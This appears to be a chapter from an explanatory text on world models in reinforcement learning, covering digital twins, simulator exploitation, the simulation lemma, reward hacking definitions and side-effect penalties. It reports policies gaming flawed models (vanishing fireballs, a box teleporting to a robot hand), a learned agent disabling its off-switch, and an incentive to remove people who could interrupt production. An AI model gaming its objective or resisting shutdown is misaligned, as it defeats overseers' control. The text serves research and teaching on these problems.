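*Darpan* (2026) tests a digital twin of a computing network with some machines near the user and others in a remote data centre. The twin predicts how long a batch of linked tasks will take. The researchers slowed the remote machines, then the connection to them, then both, and finally restored normal conditions, without signalling any of these changes to the twin. Each phase lasted 16 batches, and they repeated the experiment ten times.

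A twin that never updated had an average error of 79.1%. One that used only the latest eight batches had an error of 23.9%, and Darpan's continuous adjustment reduced this to 20.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using recent data rather than from the choice of method.

The test was favourable in one respect, because the researchers changed the speeds of the machines and the connection, and the twin had parameters for both. If a fault lay in something the twin didn't represent, updating the twin might still reduce the error for a while by adjusting the wrong component's parameters.

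A digital twin should update fast enough to follow real changes, but one that forgets old data quickly will also follow noise. *OpenTwin* (2026) describes a radio network twin that updates by blending two standard methods. Across 12 runs, half of them with artificial drift, the blend had an average error of 5.9%, compared with 8.7% and 10.6% for the two methods alone.

Engineers also want an alarm when the object changes. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) describes a 3D-printing twin that raised the alarm seven steps after the researchers introduced a change, but some versions of the twin gave frequent false alarms after updating. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) lists worn equipment, new operating conditions and deteriorating sensors among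 the causes of drift. If a deteriorating thermometer starts to read too high while the machine stays the same, a twin that adapts to the new readings becomes less accurate, even though its predictions match the data better.

### Cars, floods and elephants

The tokamak had several advantages that help a policy transfer. Physicists knew the main equations, earlier experiments supplied realistic ranges for the uncertain parameters, and measurements every tenth of a millisecond let the policy correct small errors before they grew. The policy could also avoid operating conditions that the simulator described badly. A self-driving car in traffic also gets frequent measurements, but it has no equations for other drivers and can't always avoid unfamiliar situations.

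Replaying recorded drives doesn't solve this. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the recorded traffic doesn't react if the simulated car brakes or swerves. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, therefore uses simulations in which the surrounding traffic reacts, and has driven tens of billions of miles in them. The simulator can then also be wrong about how people would react.

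Some evidence suggests that such simulators can rank driving policies. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that six versions of a policy ranked in the same order in simulation as in real vehicles, both for dangerous lane changes (correlation −0.88) and for late braking (−0.84). Xiaomi's team doesn't explain the minus signs, which would make sense if a high score meant good driving in one test and more faults in the other. The team also trained a policy in its simulator and cut collisions from 1.2% to 0.4% over 1,000 scenes. However, they measured that improvement in simulation too, so it doesn't show how well the policy works in real vehicles.

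Waymo (2026) announced a learned simulator, the Waymo World Model, in February. It adapts Genie 3 to produce what a car's cameras and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) would detect. Engineers can change the car's route, the road layout, the other traffic or the weather, for example to explore what would have happened if the car had not given way. Because Genie 3 learned from a huge range of videos, the model can also simulate things that Waymo's cars have never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant. The announcement contains no figures for how well simulated drives match real ones. Such figures would be hard to get for rare events, because there are few recordings to check the simulation against.

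One of the published scenes was a suburban street under flood water. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car met a real flood in San Antonio (The Next Web, 2026). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems. The filing doesn't establish what Waymo had simulated beforehand, so the incident can't show that simulation failed. But even when a car detects a hazard, its policy can still choose the wrong response, and a realistic picture of water doesn't determine the water's depth or its effect on the car. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars off fast roads where and when the risk of flooding was high, much as the tokamak policy avoided badly modelled plasmas.

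A second recall followed in June, after cars entered closed construction zones. The Chinese trade press article *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (DoNews, 2026) cautions against simply blaming world models, because missing a sign is a different fault from misjudging which danger matters more.

Good agreement on ordinary cases couldn't have ruled out either problem. If a simulator is right about every ordinary trip but completely wrong about one trip in 10,000, its overall success rate is off by at most 0.01 percentage points, which is too little for any correlation to reveal. The figure of 0.983 comes from 540 trials, and there is about a 95% chance that such a case would never come up in that many. Even 540 trials without an accident would be compatible with an accident rate of one in 200.

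A simulator can still help with rare cases if people use it to search for failures and then check them in reality. The Veo team generated scenes containing hazards and looked for unsafe behaviour. In one, a robot told to quickly grab a red block touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team then built both scenes with real props, and the real robot did the same things. This kind of search doesn't estimate how often such accidents would happen, and it can find only hazards that someone thought to put into the scene and that the video model can depict.

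## Why does optimisation find the errors in a model?

A policy can learn the wrong behaviour from a model that is accurate in almost every situation, because training steers the policy towards situations that score well rather than sampling situations at random. These include situations where an error in the model makes the score too high. *Model exploitation* means choosing behaviour that scores well in a model because the model is wrong about it.

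### Fireballs that vanish

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, encountered this problem in a scene from the video game Doom. The player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from the far side of a room. The reward is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

"World Models" (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained an encoder and a predictor, much like Dreamer's, on recordings of random play in a game where monsters shoot fireballs. A small controller then learned to play entirely inside the predicted game. In some runs it moved in a way that stopped the monsters from ever firing, and when a fireball began to form, its movements made the fireball disappear. Nothing a player does in the real game has this effect. The controller's inputs included the predictor's internal values,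 which is like letting a player read the game's memory, and this made it easier to find movements that manipulated the predictions.

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the model more random. The network gives probabilities for the next code, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how widely the sampled code varies. At a high temperature, fireballs fly less predictably and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason, so a trick that depends on one exact prediction often fails. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game:

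| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game. At a temperature of 0.1, the model's monsters never shoot, so the controller survived without learning to dodge. At 1.15 the controller learned to play well, and at 1.30 the model was so erratic that the controller learned less. Anyone who had seen only the scores in the model would have chosen the worst of the five controllers. Raising the temperature helps only in the right amount, as with randomising a robot simulator, and Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to find that amount.

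### A box that jumps into the hand

Much larger models have the same weakness. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. Their world model has 1.4 billion parameters, follows Dreamer 4's design and generates the pictures the robot's camera would take. It first learned from 16.5 hours of unstructured play with the real robot.

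In one rollout, the policy moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed well away from the box, but the box slid towards it.

The team used these failures to repair the model. They ran the exploiting policy on the real robot, recorded what the box did and trained the model further on both the old and new recordings. Seven rounds added 4.4 hours of recordings, about a fifth of the final data. People also explored the model through a virtual-reality headset to look for places where it predicted poorly, and the team collected more data there.

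After the repair, the same movements no longer brought the box to the hand. A policy trained in the model lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts without any practice on the real robot. A program that imitated human demonstrations succeeded in 7 of 10, but ten attempts each are too few to tell which is better. A policy trained in a smaller world model never succeeded. The trials didn't compare the model before and after repair, so they don't show how much the seven rounds contributed.

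Programs exploit hand-written simulators too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, most of them told first-hand by the researchers involved. In one account, two teams of simulated players learned hide-and-seek in a playground of movable blocks, ramps and walls. In an early version without boundaries, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it for ever. After the researchers enclosed the playground, the hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. The seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it across the floor, because the simulator let players push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground.

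Nobody planned to use these players outside the simulator, so the bugs wasted only the researchers' time. A robot that learned in simulation to move furniture by surfing on it would fail in the real world.

### How small errors add up

The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, puts a bound on how far a wrong transition rule can distort the value of a policy. The bound depends mainly on δ, the largest share of probability that the model gives to the wrong next states for any state and action. If opening the greenhouse vents gives dry air with probability 0.30 and the model uses 0.31, the share for that action is 0.01.

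A model error of 1% per step can roughly double a policy's estimated value. Suppose a policy keeps the greenhouse very hot, and the model predicts that the plants will thrive and earn a reward of 1 at every step for ever. In the real greenhouse, each hot step has a 1% chance of killing the crop, which ends the reward. The crop has a 90% chance of surviving ten steps but only a 37% chance of surviving 100. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the model's estimate of the policy's value is 100, while the real value is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.

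If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and the model has it right, the original lemma gives this limit on the error in a policy's value:

|V − V̂| ≤ γδ ÷ (1 − γ)²

For the greenhouse the limit is 99, which is almost no help when values can't exceed 100. With δ = 0.05, it would be 495. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the excess to double counting. The usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh share δ of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. They instead tracked how much of the probability the model and the world still agree on, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps. This gives

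|V − V̂| ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − γ) − 1 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − δ))

which comes to 49.75 here. That is exactly the error in the hot greenhouse, so no smaller limit could hold for every environment.

Lobel and Parr also show that when a planner chooses the policy that looks best in the model, that policy can fall short of the truly best one by up to twice this limit, because the model may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate that of the best one.

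### Why a search picks the favourable errors

The lemma covers the worst case for any policy, including one chosen at random. Searching for a high score makes bad cases much more likely.

Suppose a program compares 1,000 cautious policies with 1,000 unusual ones. Each cautious policy is really worth 50, and the model's estimates have a typical error (standard deviation) of 2, because it has plenty of data about such policies. Each unusual policy is really worth 30, and the model's estimates have a typical error of 20. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero.

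If the program took one policy of each kind at random, the model would rank the two correctly 84% of the time. But the highest estimate will be about 56 among the 1,000 cautious policies and about 95 among the unusual ones. So the program chooses an unusual policy estimated at 95 and gets 30. With a million unusual policies to choose from, the highest estimate would be about 127, and the program would still get 30. The model underrates as many policies as it overrates, but the program never chooses the underrated ones, so the underestimates don't offset the overestimates.

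The example also shows why exploits tend to lie far from the training data, where the model's errors are largest. Ha and Schmidhuber use this to explain policies that look good in a learned model but fail in the real environment. Testing the model on more recorded data of the same kind won't reveal the problem, because the policy reaches situations the recordings don't cover.

### When a model reverses the ranking

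A planner can choose well with inaccurate values, as long as the best option still gets the highest one. If venting early is really worth 60 and keeping the vents shut is worth 50, a model that estimates them at 30 and 25 still leads to the right choice. A model that estimates them at 55 and 58 is much more accurate but leads to the wrong choice.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds a definition of exploitation on this difference. Write J(π) for the value of policy π under the true transition rule and Ĵ(π) for its value under the model. The model is *exploitable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

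J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

The main theorem is that, when the range of available policies is wide enough, a model is exploitable unless it ranks every policy exactly as the world does. The range is wide enough if it includes some randomised policy and every policy that differs from it by small enough changes in the action probabilities. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, with every state reachable, and excludes the case in which the model or the world gives all policies the same value.

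The proof can be pictured with two maps of the same hills. If uphill is north on one map and east on the other, a short walk north-west climbs on the first and descends on the second. Similarly, if the direction of change that most improves a policy differs between the model and the world, some small change raises the policy's value in one and lowers it in the other, which gives a reversed pair. To avoid reversed pairs, the two directions must match at every policy. The value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and for functions of this kind, directions that match throughout one region match everywhere. So if the model has no reversed pairs in any one region, however small, it must rank all policies correctly.

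Part of the theorem is nearly true by definition, since a model's ranking can differ from the true one only if it differs on some pair of policies. The theorem also shows that these differences can't all be ties, and that they occur in every region. There will therefore be a reversed pair even among the policies that come close to the best, not just among absurd policies that no training would produce.

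The theorem doesn't establish that training will end on the worse policy in such a pair, or that the mistake will matter, because a reversal counts even if the two policies differ in value by a thousandth of a cent. The theorem also doesn't cover environments with continuous states, such as a robot's joint angles, or ones where the system can't observe the full state.

### The link with reward hacking

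The definition adapts one that Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave for proxy objectives in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They assume the dynamics are correct, and call a proxy reward *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. It scores some unequal plans as equal and some equal plans as unequal, but it never reverses the owner's order.

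Randomised policies remove this safety. The owner values cleaning only the kitchen every day at 1 a day, and cleaning only the attic on nine days out of ten at 0.9. The proxy gives them 0 and 0.9, so it ranks them in the opposite order. Skalse and colleagues prove that once all randomised policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value.

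The proof for reward hacking relies on a policy's value being a weighted sum of rewards. Value isn't a weighted sum of transition probabilities, because those multiply together over successive steps, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a new proof that covers errors in both the reward and the dynamics. It also shows that every exploitable model has a matching hackable reward, which would favour the same wrong policy even if the dynamics were correct. The converse is false, because some hackable rewards have no matching exploitable model. Suppose a machine must choose one button and press it at every step, and the reward depends only on which button it chose. No mistake about what happens next can change the ranking of the buttons, but a proxy that rewards the wrong button can.

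The two problems differ most for short lists of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that an imperfect but unhackable proxy exists for almost any finite list. Nobody has found an equivalent guarantee for models. The known counterexample is reassuring, however. It consists of three policies that every possible model ranks in the same order, so the guarantee fails there only because no model can get the ranking wrong.

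*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a competing definition that deals with the objection about tiny reversals. It counts behaviour as reward hacking only if optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than some ordinary base policy, such as typical human driving. Applied to models, the test would be whether a policy trained in the model does worse than the policy that collected the data. The Doom controller trained at a temperature of 0.1 is then a borderline case, with a score of 193 against 210 for random play, while the one trained at 1.15 does much better than random play.

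### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also excludes small reversals. It calls a model *ε-exploitable* if there are two policies where one is better by more than ε in the world and the other is better by more than ε in the model.

This version allows a guarantee. The discount factor sets an effective planning horizon of 1 ÷ (1 − γ) steps. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε is possible as long as the horizon is no longer than

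H(ε, δ) = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) ÷ 2

The proof uses Lobel and Parr's limit. If one policy is better by more than ε in the world, but the other is better by more than ε in the model, then the model's value for at least one of them must be wrong by more than ε. H is the horizon at which the largest possible error equals ε.

If ε = 1, the maximum reward for a single step, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model with δ = 0.01 then has a safe horizon of 11 steps, and one with δ = 0.0001 has a safe horizon of 101. Making the model a hundred times as accurate therefore extends the horizon only about tenfold. The possible error grows roughly with the square of the horizon, because looking twice as far ahead gives the model twice as many chances to go wrong and doubles the reward at stake when it does.

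Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of 333 steps. Ruling out reversals larger than 1 at that horizon requires δ to be below about 1 in 110,000. Allowing reversals of up to 33, a tenth of the largest possible total, raises the limit on δ to about 1 in 3,000.

A model of a robot's surroundings falls far short of even the relaxed requirement, because δ is the model's error in the worst situation. If the model predicts that the box teleports in just one pose of the hand, δ is close to 1 and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is two steps, however accurate the model is elsewhere. Measuring δ would also require trying every action in every state.

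The guarantee is usually too pessimistic. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares it with the actual reversals in a three-state environment where the largest possible value is 10. For a model with δ = 0.81, the formula allowed a reversal of up to 8.79, but the largest was 0.66. For a more accurate model with δ = 0.64, the formula allowed up to 8.52, and the largest was 4.35. The less accurate model was less exploitable because of where its errors lay.

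### Short rollouts and several models

Given the formula, an obvious defence is to use the model for only a few steps at a time. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) start each rollout from a real recorded state, as Dreamer does, and stop after k steps. The task can last for thousands of steps even though each rollout covers at most k.

They worked out how much worse the policy's real return could be than its return in these rollouts. With the terms collected, the limit is

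2 r_max × [ γᵏ ε_π ÷ (1 − γ)² + k ε_m ÷ (1 − γ) ]

Here r_max is the largest reward, ε_π measures how far the new policy differs from the one that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error under the new policy. Longer rollouts shrink the first term, because the outcome depends less on the old policy's behaviour, but they increase the second. Adding a step is worthwhile as long as γᵏ ε_π is greater than ε_m. With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.10 and ε_m = 0.09, the best length is 11 steps. If the model's error is as large as the change in the policy, the best length is zero.

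Janner and colleagues' first version of this calculation always gave zero as the best rollout length, which means not using the model at all. It used a worst-case estimate of how quickly the model's error grows as the policy moves away from the data the model was trained on. When they measured this growth, it slowed as the model received more data, which justified short rollouts. Their method needed less real experience than earlier model-based methods and eventually performed as well as the best methods that use no model. It also handled long tasks on which other model-based methods failed completely.

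With short rollouts, the policy no longer learns about distant consequences from the model. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that in the extreme case the policy maximises only its immediate reward. In practice, as in Dreamer, a critic has to estimate the rewards beyond the last step, and its estimates can be wrong too. A fixed length also ends some rollouts while the model is still accurate, so the method in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adjusts the length of each rollout to the model's uncertainty along the way.

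Janner and colleagues combined short rollouts with an *ensemble*, a set of networks each trained on a different random sample of the data. For each predicted step, the program picks one network at random. A strategy that exploits an error in only one network then usually fails, and in their experiments the combination was enough to prevent exploitation. An ensemble takes more computation, and its members can still share a mistake. If no recording contains whitefly, every network will predict a healthy crop, and their agreement will make the prediction look reliable.

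### Avoiding the weak regions or repairing them

When a system has to learn from a fixed set of recordings, designers often make it pessimistic. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes three well-known methods. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward where the networks in an ensemble disagree, much as the cooling program at the Trane sites did. MOReL stops a rollout when the uncertainty passes a threshold. COMBO lowers the estimated value of actions that the recordings don't cover.

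In the example with 2,000 policies, subtracting three times the typical error from each score would correct the choice. The best unusual policy would drop from 95 to 35 and the best cautious one from 56 to 50. But an unusual policy really worth 80 would also lose 60 points, and the program would almost certainly reject it. As Bhamidipaty and colleagues put it, these methods give up coverage in exchange for robustness.

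A penalty also depends on a good estimate of the uncertainty. Amigo and colleagues compared the spread of repeated predictions with their error, which should be similar in a well-calibrated model. The ratio of spread to error was 0.67 for their large model and 0.28 for the small one, which they call "confidently wrong". A penalty based on the small model's spread would have been far too weak.

Collecting new data in the regions where the model is weak avoids this loss of coverage, as in the humanoid's seven rounds. But it requires running a policy in the real world when it probably doesn't work there. This is acceptable for a robot grasping at a box on a table, but it would be too dangerous for a car whose policy relies on a model error that makes pedestrians vanish.

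RENEW tries to repair the model without new recordings. People are good at noticing that an object has passed through a wall, even if they couldn't demonstrate the task themselves. The method shows an annotator two predicted transitions and asks which is more realistic. If ℓ(σ) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a sequence σ, the chance that the annotator prefers σ₀ to σ₁ is taken to be

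P(σ₀ preferred to σ₁) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(ℓ(σ₁) − ℓ(σ₀)))

Training adjusts the model to make the annotators' recorded answers more likely, which raises the probability of realistic transitions. Annotators must be asked about realism, because if they are asked which route through a maze is better, they may choose the one that cuts through a wall and so reinforce the error.

A yes-or-no answer carries little information about a transition rule. Starting from scratch, the basic method needed about a million answers to match a model trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW makes better use of the answers by selecting states where an ensemble's predictions differ. In 10-by-10 mazes, a partly trained model predicted 87.6% of transitions correctly. After 1,600 answers, its accuracy rose to 93.2% when the states were chosen at random and to 97.2% when RENEW chose them. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban,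 answers about random states made the model worse, while RENEW reduced its error by about a third.

In these experiments, a program that knew the true rules answered in place of human annotators and made no mistakes. The environments were small puzzles and simple control tasks. The team measured errors and uncertainty in the model's predictions, not whether a policy could still exploit the model. Human annotators would catch only errors that look wrong. They would notice a box flying into a robot's hand, but probably not that a greenhouse model puts the chance of losing the crop at zero instead of 1% per step.

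## What happens to the things a model leaves out?

Annotators can correct a prediction only if the model makes one. A greenhouse model that covers only the air and the plants makes no predictions about the soil, so its rollouts can look realistic while the real soil gets worse every season.

### Two kinds of omission

Suppose a fertiliser raises this year's yield but leaves salt that will eventually ruin the soil. A computer that maximises yield may use too much fertiliser for two reasons.

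The soil may be missing from the *objective*. The model then predicts the salt correctly, but the reward depends only on this year's tomatoes, so the prediction doesn't affect the choice. Anyone who reads the forecast can see the problem, and the designers can fix it by adding a penalty for salt.

Or the soil may be missing from the *modelled state*. Then no rollout includes soil damage, and a new reward doesn't help because the model has no variable to penalise. The owner first has to discover that salt matters, install a probe and train the model on its readings.

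*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) classes gaps in the objective and gaps in the model together as incomplete knowledge, but its examples need different repairs. A self-driving car that speeds through a puddle and soaks pedestrians needs an objective that penalises soaking them. In Boston, self-driving cars stopped for seagulls that wouldn't move. The cars' objective of not hitting things was fine, but their model lacked the fact that birds leave when a car edges forward, which the developers later added.

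Designers can list what a task requires more easily than everything an AI system should leave alone. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions with contracts, which are also nearly always incomplete. People can't foresee every circumstance, writing terms down takes time, and courts can't enforce terms that nobody can verify. Sometimes the parties leave gaps deliberately because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. A contract to deliver peas may not mention hurricanes or rotten peas, but law and custom supply the missing terms, whereas a reward function on its own has no such support.

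### Why neglected variables go to extremes

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad.

In the greenhouse example, each extra gram of fertiliser adds a little to the yield, and the objective has no penalty for salt, so even a tiny gain justifies more salt. The computer stops adding fertiliser only when the yield stops rising or the tank is empty. This argument applies only when the neglected variable is connected to the objective in this way. The colour of the greenhouse door doesn't affect the yield, so optimising the yield gives no reason to change it.

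*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, questions whether the claim holds for modest targets. A system that should make exactly 15 widgets seems to have little reason to do anything extreme. But if its score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, its expected score is

−Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

The system can make the second term zero by producing 15 widgets on average. The first term still gives it an incentive to remove every source of variation, which might include people who could interrupt production. This incentive shrinks quickly as variation falls. If output typically varies by 3 widgets, the variance penalty is 9 points. Cutting the variation to 1 widget removes 8 of those points, and eliminating the rest removes only one more, so a small penalty for extra control could outweigh that last point.

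### When neglect becomes costly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalised this concern as a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their world has L *attributes*, all of which a person wants to increase. The attributes share limited resources, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls. A robot receives a proxy objective that covers fewer than L attributes, and it raises that objective towards the highest possible value.

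Suppose the greenhouse has two attributes, yield A and soil health B, which share 10 units of resources. The true value is ln A + ln B, so each extra unit of either attribute adds less value than the one before. The robot's proxy for this value is A alone.

| Yield A (proxy) | Soil health B | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

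Raising the yield from 2 to 5 also raises the true value, so someone who tested the robot only over that range would have good evidence that it helps. As the yield rises from 5 to 9.99, the proxy keeps improving but the true value falls from 3.22 to −2.30. The true value would fall without limit as B approached zero.

The paper's first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its minimum. That might be acceptable if the minimum isn't very bad. The second theorem gives the condition for serious loss. For every level of true value u, the possible states worth at least u must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something either impossible or bad. When this condition holds, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually brings the true value below any chosen level,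 provided that a neglected attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, this guarantee doesn't hold for at least one incomplete proxy.

The condition fails when attributes can replace each other without limit. If the true value were A + B, every way of dividing the 10 units would be worth 10, even if the robot neglected the soil. The loss is also limited if the neglected attribute cannot fall below a set level. A rule that kept soil health at 2 or above would keep the true value in the table at 2.77 or more, however strongly the robot optimised for yield.

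For this reason, the loss in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own illustration is substantial but not catastrophic. A website's recommendation program affects four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A program that maximises the sum of the first two raises each to about 7.1 and leaves the others at zero, for a total of 14.1.

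### Three remedies and what they need

Their first remedy is to hold every attribute outside the proxy constant. They prove that any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true value. If the greenhouse starts with a yield of 2, soil health of 5 and 3 idle units, the robot can use the idle units to raise the yield to 5. But if it starts with a yield of 2, soil health of 8 and no idle units, the robot can't raise the yield, even though moving 3 units from soil to yield would be an improvement.

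Another remedy is for a person to revise the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if there is no limit to how badly the robot may behave between revisions, since it could destroy the soil for a tiny gain in yield. In that case, switching the robot off at once gives the best guaranteed result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

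Under those assumptions, the proxy should contain the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, meaning the value gained per unit of resources. At a yield of 2 and soil health of 8, the sensitivities are 1/2 and 1/8, so yield is the right proxy. The sensitivities become equal when yield and soil health are both 5, and the person should stop the robot at that point. A third remedy combines the other two. In each round, the proxy covers the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest constant. The process converges on the best possible state.

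These remedies repair an incomplete objective but not an incomplete model. One relies on a person who sees the whole state to revise the proxy, and the other relies on a robot to hold soil health constant, which it can do only if it can detect changes in it. Neither remedy can start if nobody has given the system data about the soil, from probes or records.

### Penalties for side effects

A more general approach adds a penalty for changing the world, without listing everything worth protecting. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract β × d(s; s′) from the reward. Here s is the present state, s′ is a baseline for comparison, d measures the difference and β sets the strength of the penalty. Their measure, *relative reachability*, is the average loss in the ability to reach other states:

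d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), summing over all states x.

R(s; x) is 1 if the computer can get from s to x and 0 if it can't, with values in between if slower routes count for less. Suppose the vents can be open or shut and the soil healthy or ruined, which makes four states. From healthy soil the computer can reach all four. Once it has ruined the soil, it can no longer reach two of them, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. Opening a vent adds no penalty, because the computer can shut it again.

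Choosing the baseline is difficult. If it is the starting state, a robot in a sushi restaurant has a reason to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer eats it, because eating is irreversible. If the baseline is what would have happened without the robot, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the rescue. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removed both incentives in Krakovna and colleagues' small grid worlds.

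Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in the ability to achieve a set of other goals, which they call *attainable utility*:

penalty = λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅), summing over the goals i.

Qᵢ(s, a) is the value the system could get for goal i after taking action a in state s, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If an action lowers the attainable value of one goal from 10 to 4 and of another from 10 to 9, the penalty is λ × 7/20. The goals need not resemble what people want. In the grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects, because an action that removes many options usually affects a random goal too.

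This penalty also applies to gains in ability, so a robot is penalised for disabling its off-switch. The version that learned without a model disabled the switch anyway, because its penalty compared the effects of single steps and shutdown came two steps later.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) adds that doing nothing is a dangerous baseline for a car on a motorway, and that the size of an effect is a poor guide to its harm. An AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste may choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. To fix this, designers must decide which effects are bad, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

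More fundamentally, a penalty protects only what the model represents. Without the soil, the model in the four-state example would have only two states, vents open and vents shut. The computer can reach both whatever happens to the soil, so it would receive no penalty for ruining it. Attainable utility has the same limit because it calculates every Qᵢ from the same states. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that these methods assume the system's representation of the world is sufficient.

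### When people respond to the model

A model can omit something that didn't exist when its designers collected the data. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that models fitted to past behaviour are poor guides to new policies, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. This is now called the Lucas critique. In past data, unemployment was often low when inflation was high. But if a government keeps inflation high on purpose, workers and firms come to expect it and set wages accordingly, and unemployment rises again. A short trial might not reveal this, because expectations take time to adjust.

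Predictions can have the same effect as policies. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues developed a general theory of this effect, which they called *performative prediction*, in which the data a model is applied to depend on the model in use. Suppose a service publishes a forecast f of next month's tomato price. Growers send more tomatoes to market when the forecast is high, so the actual price is 6 − 0.5f euros per kilo. A forecast of €5 produces a price of €3.50. If the service keeps using the latest price as its next forecast, the next price is €4.25, and prices eventually settle at €4, where the forecast equals the actual price.

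If the growers react more strongly, so that the price is 10 − 1.5f, a forecast of €4 would still come true. But if the first forecast is €5, the next three prices are €2.50, €6.25 and €0.63, and each retraining on the newest data makes the forecast worse. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles down if people's response is weak enough. In this example, the price must change by less than €1 for each €1 change in the forecast.

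An accurate forecast can still be harmful. If a bank predicts that a borrower will default and charges a higher interest rate, the higher payments may cause the default. The bank's records would then confirm its prediction, and if its model left out the bank's own influence on the borrower, the bank would see no error to correct.

### Worlds too large to model

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage used an omelette to explain how people simplify decisions. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first or throw it away. Savage's analysis needs only two states, a good egg and a rotten one. It ignores the weather and the price of eggs. Savage called this kind of simplified problem a *small world* and contrasted it with the grand world, which includes everything that could matter. The theory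 of rational choice applies easily to a small world, but Savage had no general rule for deciding how much a small world must include.

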